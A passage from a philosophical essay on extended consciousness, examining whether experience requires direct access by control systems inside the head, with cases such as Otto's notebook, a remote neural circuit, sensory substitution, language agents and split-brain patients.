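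Vold's objection, which Chalmers accepted, concerned how much information vision delivers. She also points out that light travels faster than any signal in the brain, but a fast signal may still carry little information. Telakivi (2020), in *Extending the Extended Mind*, adds that research doesn't support describing the body as a low-pass filter. She also argues that even if experience needs fast neural processing, this makes neurons necessary for experience, not sufficient.

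Clark meant his filter to close that gap by excluding everything slower than neurons, but it does so only if every part of an experience's physical basis must work at the fastest speed. Vold compares the mind to a mechanical watch, whose parts move at different speeds and still work together. Clark accepts something similar for thinking, since he holds that slow hand gestures can be part of how a person solves a problem. He treats experience differently because of the theory of millisecond binding, and he makes his conclusion conditional on that theory or another with the same timing requirements. He also limits it to "standard human agents circa 2009", because a fast enough connection between brain and machine might extend the basis of experience. With these limits, his argument can't show that extended consciousness is impossible.

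### What makes access direct?

Chalmers then argued that information about an object reaches the control systems indirectly, through the eye. He set aside Vold's point about glasses because the relevant comparison is with information already in the brain.

Vold also used glasses to construct an example that Chalmers had been unable to find, a pair of twins who are internal duplicates but have different conscious experiences. Olga and Twin Olga have equally poor eyesight, and only Olga is wearing glasses, so she sees a clear scene while her twin sees a blur. But the lenses change the image on Olga's retina, which changes the signals sent to her brain. By the time the two women's experiences differ, their brains probably differ too, so they are no longer duplicates.

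Telakivi complains that Chalmers never specifies what he means by "direct", and she finds it hard to see how directness differs from speed. The word could mean several things.

"Direct" might mean that the route to the control systems has few steps. The brain process that goes with an experience is closer to those systems than the perceived object is, but so are the retina and the optic nerve. Counting steps ranks these by closeness, but it doesn't determine how few steps count as direct.

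A sharper rule would count access as direct if no sense organ is on the route. QP3 would then be true almost by definition, since people perceive outside things through their sense organs. But the rule doesn't explain why sense organs should matter. Receptors in the eye convert light into electrical signals, and neurons convert electrical signals into chemical ones at most of the junctions between them. It's unclear why the first conversion should rule out experience when the brain performs the second all the time.

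Perhaps access is indirect when it goes through another conscious state, as when Otto has to see the page before he can act on the address. This rule would cover standing beliefs as well as notebooks. But people also take in some things, such as masked words, without consciously perceiving them, and under this rule their access to those things would be direct. Chalmers allows that a mind might extend through unconscious perception, so QP3 would no longer cover every case he counts as extension.

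A better rule comes from the test by which Chalmers concluded that the visual cortex screens off the retina. It works for the notebook too. Let X be the state of an outside thing, B the state of the person's brain, and C what her control systems can do with the information at that moment. The brain screens off the outside thing if:

P(C | B, X) = P(C | B)

Once the state of a person's brain is fixed, the state of an outside object makes no further difference to what the person can do now. Suppose Otto has just read "53rd Street" and someone changes the page to "51st Street" before he looks again. He will still say "53rd", because his control systems are using the record in his brain.

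This also explains what is special about the senses. They produce a new record, which can guide behaviour after the object has changed or gone. As before, the test has to stop at the last stages where the information is still usable in many ways. With that limit, QP3 becomes the factual claim that whenever we perceive something, the brain makes a record that screens off the thing perceived.

### An open notebook

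Wheeler (2015), in *Extended Consciousness*, describes a case that seems to challenge this claim. Otto is walking to the museum with his notebook open, and his brain never stores the address. When a passer-by asks where he is going, Otto forms a conscious belief that the museum is on 53rd Street. Wheeler thinks the physical basis of that belief might include the notebook page. He compares Otto to someone using a navigation app who can name her destination but can give its address only while looking at the screen. He admits that Otto's brain might equally well store the address until he arrives, but he warns against simply assuming that the content of a conscious belief has to be in the brain.

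The screening test works without that assumption. An experimenter could cover the page just as Otto opens his mouth to answer. If he still says "53rd Street", his brain had the address at that moment, however briefly. If the passer-by asked for a 40-digit number, Otto would have to keep looking back at the page. He could then say only the digits he had just read, and he probably wouldn't be conscious of the others in any detail. In both cases, the page supplies his experience but doesn't itself make the content available.

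Someone could accept this and still deny QP3. The direct access condition concerns the information a conscious state carries, and doesn't require every part of the state to have direct access. Suppose Otto's belief has two parts, a brain process and the page. The brain process makes the address directly available, so the whole state's information is directly available. The state also involves sensorimotor interaction, because Otto is reading. It therefore meets two conditions that are incompatible according to QP3.

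It is more reasonable to require that each part of the process contribute to making the information directly available than to require that each part do so by itself. A single neuron in the visual cortex cannot make a face available for speech and planning, but it can contribute a little. Once Otto's brain has its own record, the page contributes nothing until he looks again. Duplicate records within the brain complicate the test, since each might seem to make the other unnecessary. But if one failed, the other could take over at once, whereas the page could help only after another look.

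QP3 needs this requirement, but Turner's five lines don't contain it. Chalmers comes closer to stating it when he says that the physical processes that go with consciousness are those that support direct availability. A supporter of extended experience who rejects the requirement has to explain why the page is part of Otto's conscious belief even though it makes no difference to what he can do with the address. It isn't enough that he got the address from the page, because he also needed the lamp that lit the page, and the lamp isn't part of his belief.

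### A circuit 30 kilometres away

Clark's original Diva lost the ability to divide, but losing a thinking skill need not change experience. Vold imagines a device, the iCog, that tests the question about experience more directly. Surgeons replace a patient's failing neurons with silicon chips that do the same work, and put the chips in a device on her ear that is wired to the rest of her brain.

Suppose that Diva has lost a circuit that contributes to her conscious experience of faces, and that a device 30 kilometres away, linked to her brain by radio, now performs the circuit's function. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the distance adds about 0.1 milliseconds each way, which is the time a nerve signal moving at 10 metres per second takes to travel one millimetre. The transmitter and receiver would probably add more delay than the distance. As far as timing goes,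 the device could exchange signals with Diva's visual areas much as the lost circuit did, and her brain would have no separate record that could screen off the device.

A greater distance would eventually delay signals too much. One cycle of a 40-hertz rhythm lasts 25 milliseconds, the time a radio signal takes to travel 3,750 kilometres and back. A device on the Moon would need more than two and a half seconds to receive a signal and reply, too long to take part in the exchange that workspace theorists place within the first 300 milliseconds. But the delay wouldn't turn the connection into perception. Light from a phone held 30 centimetres away reaches the eye in a billionth of a second, yet access to the phone is still indirect. Directness is therefore not just speed, contrary to Telakivi's suspicion.

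Whether Diva would still experience faces is uncertain because, as Turner points out, nobody knows if silicon can support consciousness. Vold avoids this doubt with a second version of her device, made of living neurons and joined to the brain by a long nerve fibre. That version would have to stay close to the head, because even at 100 metres per second, a signal would take five minutes to travel 30 kilometres along the fibre.

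Turner and Chalmers disagree about what such cases mean for direct access. Turner writes that only information in the brain can be directly available for global control, because information from outside has to pass through several subsystems first. Chalmers says an extended circuit may support relatively direct access. Chalmers seems to be right, since Turner's reason applies to information that arrives through the senses, and Diva's device doesn't use them. Turner's argument doesn't need the strong claim that only information in the brain is directly available, because QP3 covers only states that involve sensorimotor interaction.

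| Meaning of "direct" | Otto's notebook | Diva's distant circuit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few steps | Indirect | Depends on how many steps the link adds | Nothing fixes how many are too many |
| No sense organ on the route | Indirect | Direct | Doesn't explain why sense organs matter |
| No conscious perception on the route | Indirect | Direct | Counts unconsciously perceived things as directly available |
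| No later record that screens it off | Indirect | Direct | Needs a rule for where to stop |

The direct access condition therefore doesn't confine conscious states to the organism. One could count Diva's device as part of her organism, as one might a replacement hip. But if a machine 30 kilometres away can be part of an organism just because it performs the right function for the brain, the claim that experience stays inside the organism no longer limits where experience can be.

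A link to the brain doesn't guarantee direct access either. Suppose a camera sends pictures by radio to Diva's visual cortex. The signals bypass her eyes, but the camera does their job, and her cortex makes a record that can guide her after the camera has turned away. Chalmers suggests that brain–computer interfaces are closer to extended circuits than to perception, but that depends on what the device does. Vold argues that the boundary where perception begins can move outwards, for example to the surface of a bionic hand. If it does, Chalmers's proposed boundary of experience can move without disappearing.

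### Seeing as a skill

QP3 fits what the philosopher Susan Hurley called the input-output picture, in which information enters through the senses, the brain processes it, and action follows. Hurley rejected this picture. In 2001 Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë proposed that seeing is a way of exploring the world, guided by practical knowledge of how movement changes what the senses receive. When a person walks towards a door, its image grows, and when she turns her head, the image slides to one side. O'Regan and Noë call such regularities sensorimotor contingencies. Vision has different ones from hearing or touch, and they propose that this difference explains why seeing feels different from hearing.

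Noë found support for the theory in a device that Paul Bach-y-Rita invented for blind people. A camera on the user's head or shoulder controls a grid of vibrators against her back, abdomen or thigh. Wheeler reports that users who moved the camera themselves soon learned to judge the number, size and position of distant objects and to reach for them. Some users of a version for the tongue have reported the waterfall illusion, in which still objects seem to move after someone has watched steady motion. According to Clark, the feeling of being touched fades after a while, and users duck when a ball flies towards them.

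Noë argued in 2009 that the change from touch to something more like sight can't come from new wiring in the brain. Researchers had rewired newborn ferrets so that the areas normally used for hearing processed signals from the eyes, but adult human brains are less flexible, and users adapt to the device too quickly for rewiring to explain the change. He concluded that the world is part of the machinery of consciousness. Wheeler replies that a network can change its pattern of activity, and so behave very differently, without changing its connections. The new experience could therefore come from a different pattern of activity in the existing wiring.

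Clark raises a different objection, that moving the camera may train the brain, which may then be enough to produce the experience. Hurley tried to get around this by arguing that a given pattern of brain activity goes with seeing rather than touch because using the device and using one's eyes involve the same pattern of interaction with the world. Clark points out that this could explain the character of the experience without making the interaction part of its physical basis. The device also doesn't threaten QP3, because its signals enter through the skin.

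A wall covered with identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe, an example Noë took from Dennett, is a more difficult case for the direct access condition. A visitor says she sees a wall of Marilyns, but her eyes can pick out the details of only a few portraits at a time. According to Noë, the others are present to her because she knows, in a practical sense, that she could see them by looking. If she really experiences the details of the far portraits, then QP2 is false, because she experiences something only indirectly available. The information would be on the wall and not in her brain, and she would have to move her eyes to get it.

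But her experience may be less detailed. If she experiences only that there are many more portraits like the ones in front of her, her brain already has that information and she can report it straight away. This reading fits Noë's description well. It also fits Clark's reply that her ability to get more detail concerns what she could experience, whereas the debate is about the basis of her present experience. Noë answers that even the portrait she is looking at has details she hasn't yet attended to, so experience is virtual "all the way in". Clark finds this answer obscure, and it's hard to see how it could place any part of her present experience on the wall.

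In 2012 the philosopher Dave Ward argued more generally that if experience is a relationship between a perceiver and her environment, facts about what is inside her can't determine whether she is having a given experience, because they can't determine whether the relationship holds. Wheeler asks what the relationship requires. If the perceiver has to be moving and exploring, she would see nothing whenever she stood still and stared. If she only has to be ready to explore, her brain could contain everything that makes her ready.

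Ward could point out that the eyes are almost never still, and that an image fades if an experimenter keeps it fixed on the retina. These facts make the first option less absurd, but they show only that seeing depends on movement, as it depends on light. Wheeler also distinguishes what an experience is from the machinery that realises it. An experience could be a relation to a wall even if the wall were not part of that machinery.

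### Can a loop have direct access?

Clark thinks the best argument for extended experience combines two ideas. One is that the brain, body and world affect each other continuously, so nobody can cleanly separate their contributions. The other is that some experiences require a particular sequence of brain states, which in nature only the right interaction with the world can produce. Noë's example is the taste of wine, which people can perhaps experience only by rolling a liquid over the tongue. If so, he suggests, the wine and the rolling are part of the basis of the experience.

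Clark doesn't think a brain in a vat would show that the body and the world play no part in normal experience. Scientists might give a living brain the experience of tasting wine by feeding it signals like those from a tongue, but their equipment would be doing what the body and the world normally do. Clark compares this to a vat that replaces a damaged brain area needed for seeing motion, which wouldn't show that the area plays no part in normal motion vision. He also denies that the wine is part of the experience just because it drives the brain, since a television transmitter drives the picture without being part of the set. He considered this a stalemate and used the bandwidth argument to resolve it.

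Turner reports that Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein used the same two ideas in 2019 to answer Chalmers. They agree that the way Otto gets information from his notebook is incompatible with direct access. But they claim that enactive perception involves a different kind of sensorimotor interaction, in which sensing and acting shape each other and the brain's activity could not unfold as it does without causes in the environment. They argue that this kind of interaction is compatible with direct access.

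Their reply is strongest against a test applied to a single moment. A perceiver's present brain state doesn't screen off the world's influence on what she will be able to do a second from now, because her eyes will bring in something new. Yet if we hold fixed the whole sequence of her brain states during that second, the world again seems to make no further difference to what she can say, remember or plan. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein could answer that this sequence never occurs without the right surroundings. That may be true, but it makes the surroundings a necessary cause, which Clark already accepts.

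To refute QP3, enactivists need a case in which outside information guides many kinds of behaviour without the brain first making a usable record of it. Two-way influence between brain and world isn't enough by itself. The taster's tongue moves the wine and the wine affects her tongue, but her speech and memory can use the flavour only through the signals her tongue sends to her brain. However, Turner can't dismiss enactivism merely because it conflicts with the direct access condition, since an enactivist may take the conflict as a reason to reject the condition.

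In 2012 Clark tried another way of keeping the basis of experience in the head. Telakivi explains that Clark appealed to predictive processing, the theory that the brain predicts its sensory input and corrects its mistakes. According to Clark, the same predictive process produces both dreams and waking perception, so they have the same internal basis. Ken Pepper replied that a waking scene is more stable than a dream because the world stays there for the perceiver to check. He added that Clark elsewhere treats the movements people use to shape their sensory input as part of their thinking, so Clark should also treat them as part of perceiving.

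Pepper's second point is a problem for Clark's combination of views. It is less of a problem for QP3, because checking the world is itself a way of getting a new record of it. Dreams support the idea that records in the brain can be enough for some experiences, but as Clark warned in 2009, what is true of dreams may not be true of all experience.

All of these replies assume that information has to reach control systems inside the head. An early suggestion by Clark and Chalmers points to an alternative. They proposed that Otto's reading isn't perception from the standpoint of the larger system of man and notebook. If that larger system controls Otto's behaviour, the address might seem to have reached the control system before he reads it. Chalmers now calls the suggestion something of a stretch, because Otto plainly sees the notebook. A simpler problem is that information can be inside a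 system without being directly available to the parts that control behaviour, as stored memories show.

The case for treating the information in Otto's notebook as directly available would be stronger if the notebook controlled some of his behavior. Suppose Otto used a wheelchair whose computer stored the museum's address and steered him there. The address would then be directly available to a system that controls where he goes, though not to the systems that control what he says.

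## Must global control belong to a single system?

Whether the address stored in Otto's wheelchair is available for global control depends on which systems count as in control. Turner does not say how to identify them. There is little need to in a healthy person, who has one brain, one body and one voice. In some patients, however, these no longer form a single system, and some philosophers think that countries and computer programs raise the same problem.

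### Four readings of "one system"

Someone who calls a set of control systems a single system could mean any of four things:

- **One location:** the parts lie together in an unbroken region of space.
- **One body:** the parts take in information through the same body and act through it.
- **One workspace:** the parts exchange information through the same limited-capacity workspace.
- **Joint guidance:** the parts can use the same piece of information together, so that what the subject says, does and plans can be adjusted to fit.

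QP2 entails only joint guidance. Suppose a fire alarm rings in an office. One employee leaves, another telephones the fire brigade and a third looks for an extinguisher. The news of the fire guides several kinds of behaviour, but the three people may know nothing about each other. Someone alone in the building could coordinate her responses, for example by putting off telephoning until she was outside, or by shouting a warning on her way to the door. If global control did not require this kind of coordination, any signal that set off enough separate reflexes would count as available for it.

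QP2 says that for every conscious state, some system exercises global control and has direct access to the information the state carries. This allows for more than one such system. It also allows one system to have access to some of a person's conscious states and another to have access to the rest. The other three readings therefore need further premises.

| Reading | Does QP2 entail it? | Premise it needs |
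|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Yes | None |
| One workspace | No | Only a single shared exchange can provide joint guidance |
| One body | No | Control systems without a common body could not have a conscious subject's point of view |
| One location | No | Parts that are far apart cannot exchange signals in the way that global control requires |

The premise about workspaces is doubtful, because Chalmers thinks the brain may well have several mechanisms of availability. The premise about location looks false if Diva's distant circuit can perform the same function as the one she lost. The premise about bodies has been defended in more detail.

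### A body to serve

Shanahan (2005), in *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, accepts the workspace theory but argues that a workspace makes something a conscious subject only if the workspace serves a body that is in one place.

He begins with two requirements for any workspace. Every process that receives a broadcast must be able to interpret it, including which part of the world it is about. The processes must also serve a common purpose, because otherwise no coalition would be a better winner than another.

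An animal's body meets both needs. It moves as a single object and can't go in two directions at once. Its sense organs travel with it, so they all take in the world from the same place, and messages in the brain can leave much out. Shanahan compares them to the signal in a thermostatic shower, which amounts to "too hot" without specifying which water or when. If a cat walks into the room and draws someone's gaze, any process in her brain can send a message about it without distinguishing it from every other cat. The processes also share the job of keeping the body safe and well by moving its muscles. The workspace therefore always broadcasts information about this body's situation, as it appears from where the body is. Shanahan thinks this gives an organism a point of view and makes it a subject of experience.

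He contrasts this with a local radio station in the countryside. People phone in with news of car accidents and jumble sales, and the station chooses what to broadcast. The callers correspond to the specialised processes and the station to the workspace. A caller can't say "that car over there", because the listeners aren't with her, but she can say "the bypass east of Aylsham". Everyone understands the message, but it doesn't come from a viewpoint they all share.

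Shanahan mentions that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger allows for "distributed beings", whose sense organs are widely scattered and whose experience has no centre. Shanahan holds that they could not be conscious subjects.

His argument doesn't quite establish this. It shows that having a body is one way to give a workspace what it needs, but his own radio station example shows that messages can be intelligible to everyone without a shared body. A common purpose seems possible without one too. A single control system could run a fleet of patrol boats, with cameras all over a harbour and the single task of guarding it. Every message could give a position on a map, and the task would determine which message was most urgent. The fleet would lack only a "here". Shanahan thinks a conscious subject must have one. Metzinger disagrees, and the requirements of a workspace don't settle the question.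 The only subjects we know of have bodies like ours, so it's hard to tell whether experience needs a "here" or ours just happens to have one.

Shanahan is also confident because, drawing on Wittgenstein, he rejects the idea that experience is a private inner fact that no observer could discover. Wittgenstein imagined a diarist who writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation that he can't describe to anyone else, and asked what could make an entry right or wrong. If nothing about experience is hidden, Shanahan argues, we can find out whether there is anything it is like to be a bat or a robot by looking for a suitably embodied workspace. But someone could agree that nothing is hidden and still think the patrol boats qualify.

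Even if Shanahan is right, it matters only which body the processes serve, not whether they are inside it. Diva's distant circuit still serves the same eyes and hands as the rest of her brain, so the one-body reading does not entail the one-location reading. Shanahan also allows that people can use technology to project their point of view to a remote place, because they already have a point of view centred on their own bodies.

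### Countries and companies

In 2015 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists hold that everything, including experience, is physical. They usually accept that very different kinds of animal are conscious, and Schwitzgebel thinks they should accept the same of strange aliens. He imagines squid-like creatures whose brains are spread through detachable limbs that communicate by light. If these creatures behave intelligently, he argues, it would be prejudice to deny them experience just because their parts don't touch. The United States also has many parts that exchange a huge amount of information. It responds to threats, keeps track of its own condition and pursues goals. Schwitzgebel challenges materialists to say what it lacks.

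Christian List has argued that some groups, such as companies and courts, are agents in their own right, able to hold a view and act on it. In 2018 he tentatively concluded that there is nothing it is like to be such a group. He relied on integrated information theory, which implies that the members are conscious but the group is not, because the members are much more tightly integrated within their own brains than with each other.

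QP2 does not exclude groups without an additional premise, such as Shanahan's requirement of a body or the exclusion rule that List's theory provides. A person who reads a memo has indirect access to it, because the access is through the senses, but the question is whether the group has direct access. If the group's control system consists of people, their reading takes place inside that system, just as Otto's reading would take place inside the larger system of Otto and his notebook.

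Schwitzgebel can't use QP2 to reach his conclusion either, because it states only a necessary condition. A country could make information directly available for joint guidance and still have no experience. Anyone who thinks that broadcast through a workspace is sufficient for experience faces a greater difficulty, because they have to find a relevant difference between the radio station and a brain or accept that the village and its station together have experiences.

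### Programs that pass text

Supporters and critics of the workspace theory have also discussed language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act and that keep their observations and plans as text. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued in 2024 that if the workspace theory is true of experience, some language agents come close to meeting its conditions, and fairly small design changes might meet the rest. The agents they discuss have modules for jobs such as perceiving, remembering and planning, which pass text to each other. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see no reason why text could not carry a broadcast.

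In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published a list of indicators of consciousness, four of which they took from global workspace theory. A system should have specialised parts that can work in parallel, a workspace with limited capacity, broadcast from the workspace to all the parts, and attention that depends on the system's current state, so that it can consult one part after another during a complex task. Embodiment is a separate indicator, so on their approach a system could have all four workspace features without it.

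A shared text file may not meet even these conditions. If every module can read everything in the file, it is closer to a blackboard than to Baars's limited-capacity workspace. A designer could add a bottleneck, but would also have to show that the modules compete to get through it. Shanahan would have a different objection to an agent that handles only text. Its messages might identify everything by name, like the calls to the radio station, and never describe anything from a viewpoint.

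Counting systems by location also clearly gives the wrong number for language agents. A company can use one copy of a model to run many agents at once, each with its own text and task. Text in one agent's file can't guide what the others do, so by the standard of joint guidance they are separate systems, even though they all run on the same machines.

### One body and two hemispheres

Split-brain patients raise the opposite problem, because they have one body and may have more than one system of global control. In the mid-twentieth century, surgeons began to treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite side of the visual field and has finer control over the opposite hand. In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere.

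In the classic split-brain experiments, a patient looks at the centre of a screen while a picture appears briefly to one side. He can name a picture on the right, but when it appears on the left he says he saw nothing, even though his left hand can pick out the matching object. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers on different sides of the debate, describes a patient called Joe. When the word "Texas" appeared on his left, he drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and could not explain why.

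Joe also learned to play a guessing game with himself. An experimenter flashed a digit on his left, he guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the answer was higher or lower. This looks like two agents sharing a body, but De Haan and colleagues point out that he might have known the answer all along and had trouble saying it, and the game just helped him find the word.

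Outside the laboratory, patients seem ordinary. They report feeling the same as before the operation, and their families notice little difference, though researchers have not observed their daily lives systematically.

Some information also crosses between the hemispheres in experiments. Patients can usually tell whether two sloping lines, one on each side, would meet if extended. They can see a dot jump from one side to the other. They can detect a flash anywhere in the visual field and say where it was. But most can't tell whether a shape on the left matches one on the right.

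### Answering from either side

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged the textbook account in *Split brain*, a study of two patients. The patients couldn't compare shapes across the midline, but wherever a stimulus appeared, they knew it was there and reported its location, orientation and identity well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, including when they were highly confident, which the researchers took as a sign that they had consciously seen the stimulus. The researchers concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver. De Haan and colleagues compare this idea to watching a film in which the sound and the picture are out of step.

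Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, objected that the hemispheres might have been helping each other through cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere makes a small movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, and the other uses it as a hint. In an earlier experiment, a patient called L.B. could name any digit from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer to name larger digits. He admitted that he counted under his breath until a number "stood out".

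There are other possible explanations too. The operation spares connections deeper in the brain, which could carry rough information about where something is, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. Another patient, J.W., saw the word "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. The hemispheres apparently took turns controlling his left hand, which drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog.

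The two groups also describe the results differently. Volz and colleagues say that the patient in the main experiment could report the location of a stimulus on the "wrong" side but not its identity, as they would expect if simple cues were passing between the hemispheres. Pinto and colleagues report above-chance recognition of identity too, over the whole set of tasks. Response times could help show whether cues explain this. Patients pointed to a location about as quickly with either hand, but Volz and colleagues complain that Pinto's group gave no times for the experiments with spoken answers. In the 1971 experiments on L.B. and another patient, spoken choices between two numbers took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer when the number was on the left.

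New patients have since shown the older pattern. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery, and a fourth, B.T., who still had about a centimetre of it. In one task, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other.

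| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand | Difference in proportion correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B.T. | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| N.R. | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.50 |
| L.J. | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0.75 |
| T.J. | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0.87 |

T.J. insisted she felt nothing when the experimenter put an object in her left hand, but her left thumb had located every touch on that hand. She couldn't arrange four coloured blocks into a square with her right hand, and she said something was wrong with her eyes. Her left hand then copied most of the patterns easily.

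The results for T.J. are striking, but some of the other tests had only three to five trials. Bekir and colleagues counted a patient as disconnected if he did better than chance within one hemisphere but not significantly better than chance across the two. N.R. named three of the five objects in his left hand, when guessing would have given him about one. This counted as a failure because it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). With so few trials, such a failure is weak evidence that no information passed between the hemispheres.

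Timing may explain part of the disagreement with Pinto's group. Bekir's three fully split patients were tested six months to three years after surgery, whereas Pinto's were tested many years after theirs and had more time to learn to compensate. B.T.'s case suggests that a small remnant of the callosum can be enough to keep the hemispheres working together, at least after some years of adjustment.

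### Two streams, one stream or a switch

Volz and colleagues conclude that each hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness. The right hemisphere can match pictures to words, remember them and start suitable actions without the speaking hemisphere knowing. They also cite tasks in which being split is an advantage. Split-brain patients could remember two sequences of patterns at once, one on each side, which other people could not do. The patients also searched a display about twice as fast when it was divided between the two sides, while people with an intact callosum did not.

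These experiments show that the hemispheres can work in parallel, but not that both are conscious, since even an intact brain does many things in parallel unconsciously. The philosopher Tim Bayne used the possibility that only one hemisphere is conscious at a time in a different account, published in 2008. He proposed that consciousness switches between the hemispheres, so that the patient has one stream whose contents come first from one side and then from the other. On this view, when the left hand picks out an object that the patient says he didn't see, the two responses come from different moments in that stream.

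Switching explains why patients seem to be one person, but it is less convincing when both hemispheres do something demanding at the same time. Bayne would have to say that one of them is doing it unconsciously, even though we would conclude that the hemisphere was conscious if it did the same thing alone. QP2 allows this, because available information need not be conscious. But if direct availability were sufficient for experience, two hemispheres that had directly available information at the same time would both be conscious.

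De Haan and colleagues think that the workspace theory seems to favour two streams of consciousness, because each hemisphere has its own prefrontal hub from which to broadcast. Integrated information theory also predicts two, since information is far more integrated within each hemisphere than between them. On Lamme's theory, patients might have a single consciousness but be unable to report all of it from either side. The workspace prediction is uncertain because the workspace is a network with no single centre. Two hubs could belong to one workspace if the deeper connections carried enough information between them.

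The review also suggests a test of joint guidance. Researchers would ask a patient to choose freely among four options and show the choice by imagining, for example, a particular movement. They would use a scanner to read the answer from each hemisphere separately. Two independent agents with no preferences would agree on about a quarter of the trials. If the hemispheres agreed no more often than that, it would be hard to argue that one agent was choosing. Frequent agreement would be harder to interpret, because two hemispheres with the same past might have the same habits.

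### Cues in place of the callosum

Some philosophers, including Charles Marks and Michael Tye, have suggested that split-brain patients have a unified consciousness in daily life and that it splits only during experiments. Thomas Nagel thought this was ad hoc, because an experiment doesn't change the patient's brain and so shouldn't create a second mind. He added that patients give unified and divided responses within the same session.

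Downey (2017), in *Split-brain syndrome and extended perceptual consciousness*, replies that Nagel assumed that only the brain matters. Outside the laboratory, a patient moves his head and eyes, so both hemispheres soon receive the same information. An experimenter prevents this by making him stare at a dot. Downey argues that the movements do the job the corpus callosum used to do, so by the parity principle they are part of the basis of the patient's unified perception.

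Downey takes from Susan Hurley a rule for telling whether a split-brain patient who cues himself has one centre of consciousness or two. If he gives the cues deliberately, he has two centres that are cooperating, but if the cues have become automatic, they are part of a single one. Downey describes patients at what he considers different stages of learning this skill. N.G. would pause and point with her chin before she pointed with her hand, and she stopped when the experimenter asked her to. R.M. could not name an ashtray in his left hand until he struck the table with it and heard the sound. Monkeys with split brains also seem to cue themselves. They solved a task that should have been impossible for them, but could no longer do so once Michael Gazzaniga fitted a device that stopped them from tilting their heads.

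There is little evidence that cues become automatic in people. Downey's stages come from different patients, not from one who progressed through them. One of his more advanced examples is a patient who saw "ten" on one side and "o'clock" on the other and drew a clock showing ten. He admits that nobody investigated whether the patient did this deliberately.

Even an automatic cue might not provide direct access. When a patient pricks himself with a pencil to find out what is in his left hand, the speaking hemisphere learns about the pencil through the skin. It then has its own record, so he can still say "pencil" after someone has taken the pencil away. With practice he might do this faster and without noticing, but the information would still take the same route. Turning the head is an even weaker link. It lets both hemispheres get information from the world but need not carry any from one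 to the other, just as two people can look at the same painting without sharing an experience of it.

Downey could answer that the callosum also transmits copies. In a healthy brain, a word in the left visual field reaches the speaking hemisphere only after the callosum carries signals across, and the left hemisphere's record might then screen off the right's. But the callosum works in both directions all the time, so the activity in each hemisphere keeps depending on the activity in the other. L.B.'s counting is much slower and less continuous, but if a patient's cues ever matched the callosum in both respects, the case for treating them differently would be much weaker and QP3 would be in doubt.

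Downey also defines consciousness in terms of access. If his account is right, one extended system has access to what both hemispheres perceive. He would need a further argument to show that there is one experience of it.

### Access that is only partly shared

Both sides usually ask whether a patient has one conscious mind or two. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Schechter, have considered a third possibility, that the patient's consciousness is partly unified.

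For access, at least, this makes good sense. Suppose a split-brain patient sees a square on the right and a circle on the left, and hears a bell. Systems in the left hemisphere can use the square and the bell together, and systems in the right can use the circle and the bell together, but no system can use the square and the circle together. If two items are accessible together when some control system has direct access to both, then being accessible together is not a transitive relation, so it doesn't have to sort a person's information into separate, complete sets.

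Bayne and Chalmers think that access can fail to be unified but experience cannot. To illustrate the failure of access, they used Sperling's experiment, in which people can report any row of letters when a tone cues it, but not the whole display. Shanahan replied that if a workspace broadcasts A and broadcasts B, it makes no sense to say that it doesn't broadcast A and B together. In his view, the workspace never holds all the rows in detail at once, because much of the detail stays in an unconscious store until the tone sounds.

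Pinto's patients look like a counterexample, since they could report a shape on either side but couldn't say whether two shapes matched. Shanahan could again answer that the shapes enter the workspace at different times. *Visual integration across fixation* reports that the split-brain patient D.D.C. was very poor at matching stimuli on opposite sides, though he felt confident that he was doing well. When the task forced him to proceed deliberately, one step at a time, he could combine information from both sides. This fits a single system that dealt with the two sides in turn, but it also fits two systems that had time to exchange information.

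QP2 is compatible with partial unity because it applies to each state separately. The states representing the square and the circle can both be conscious as long as each is directly available to some system for global control. If Bayne and Chalmers are right that experience can't be partly unified, then a patient with overlapping access must have either one complete experience or two separate ones, and we can't tell which from his pattern of access. An access requirement can therefore be true without determining the boundaries of a subject.

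Unity can also be partial within a given patient, since the hemispheres may share some kinds of information more than others. N.R. lost less than T.J. in the touch task, but only her left hand did well with the blocks, while he could use either hand.

### Two brains with a bridge

If the sound of the bell guides both hemispheres, it might do so through two copies of a state or through a single state that both can use. The Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born joined at the head in 2006, may be the closest real case of a shared state.

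Scans show a bridge of tissue between the girls' thalami, deep in their brains. Their family says that one girl can tell what is in front of the other's eyes, and that one can taste what the other is eating. Press accounts in 2011 described a test in which doctors covered one girl's eyes, flashed a light at the other, and recorded a response from the first girl's head. Because the girls' brains are so close together, electrodes on one scalp might pick up activity from the other brain. The test therefore can't show by itself that the signal crossed the bridge, let alone that the first girl saw the light.

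Suppose the family is right about the tasting. The bridge might carry taste signals from one brain to the other, where they would produce a second state. The girls would then have similar experiences with a common cause, like two people hearing the same bell. They would share a state only if one brain process made the taste directly available to both sets of control systems. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to interrupt the process in one girl's brain. If the other girl could still report and act on the taste, she had her own record of it. If both lost it at once, that would be evidence of a shared process, unless the interruption had simply cut off the signals to a second process.

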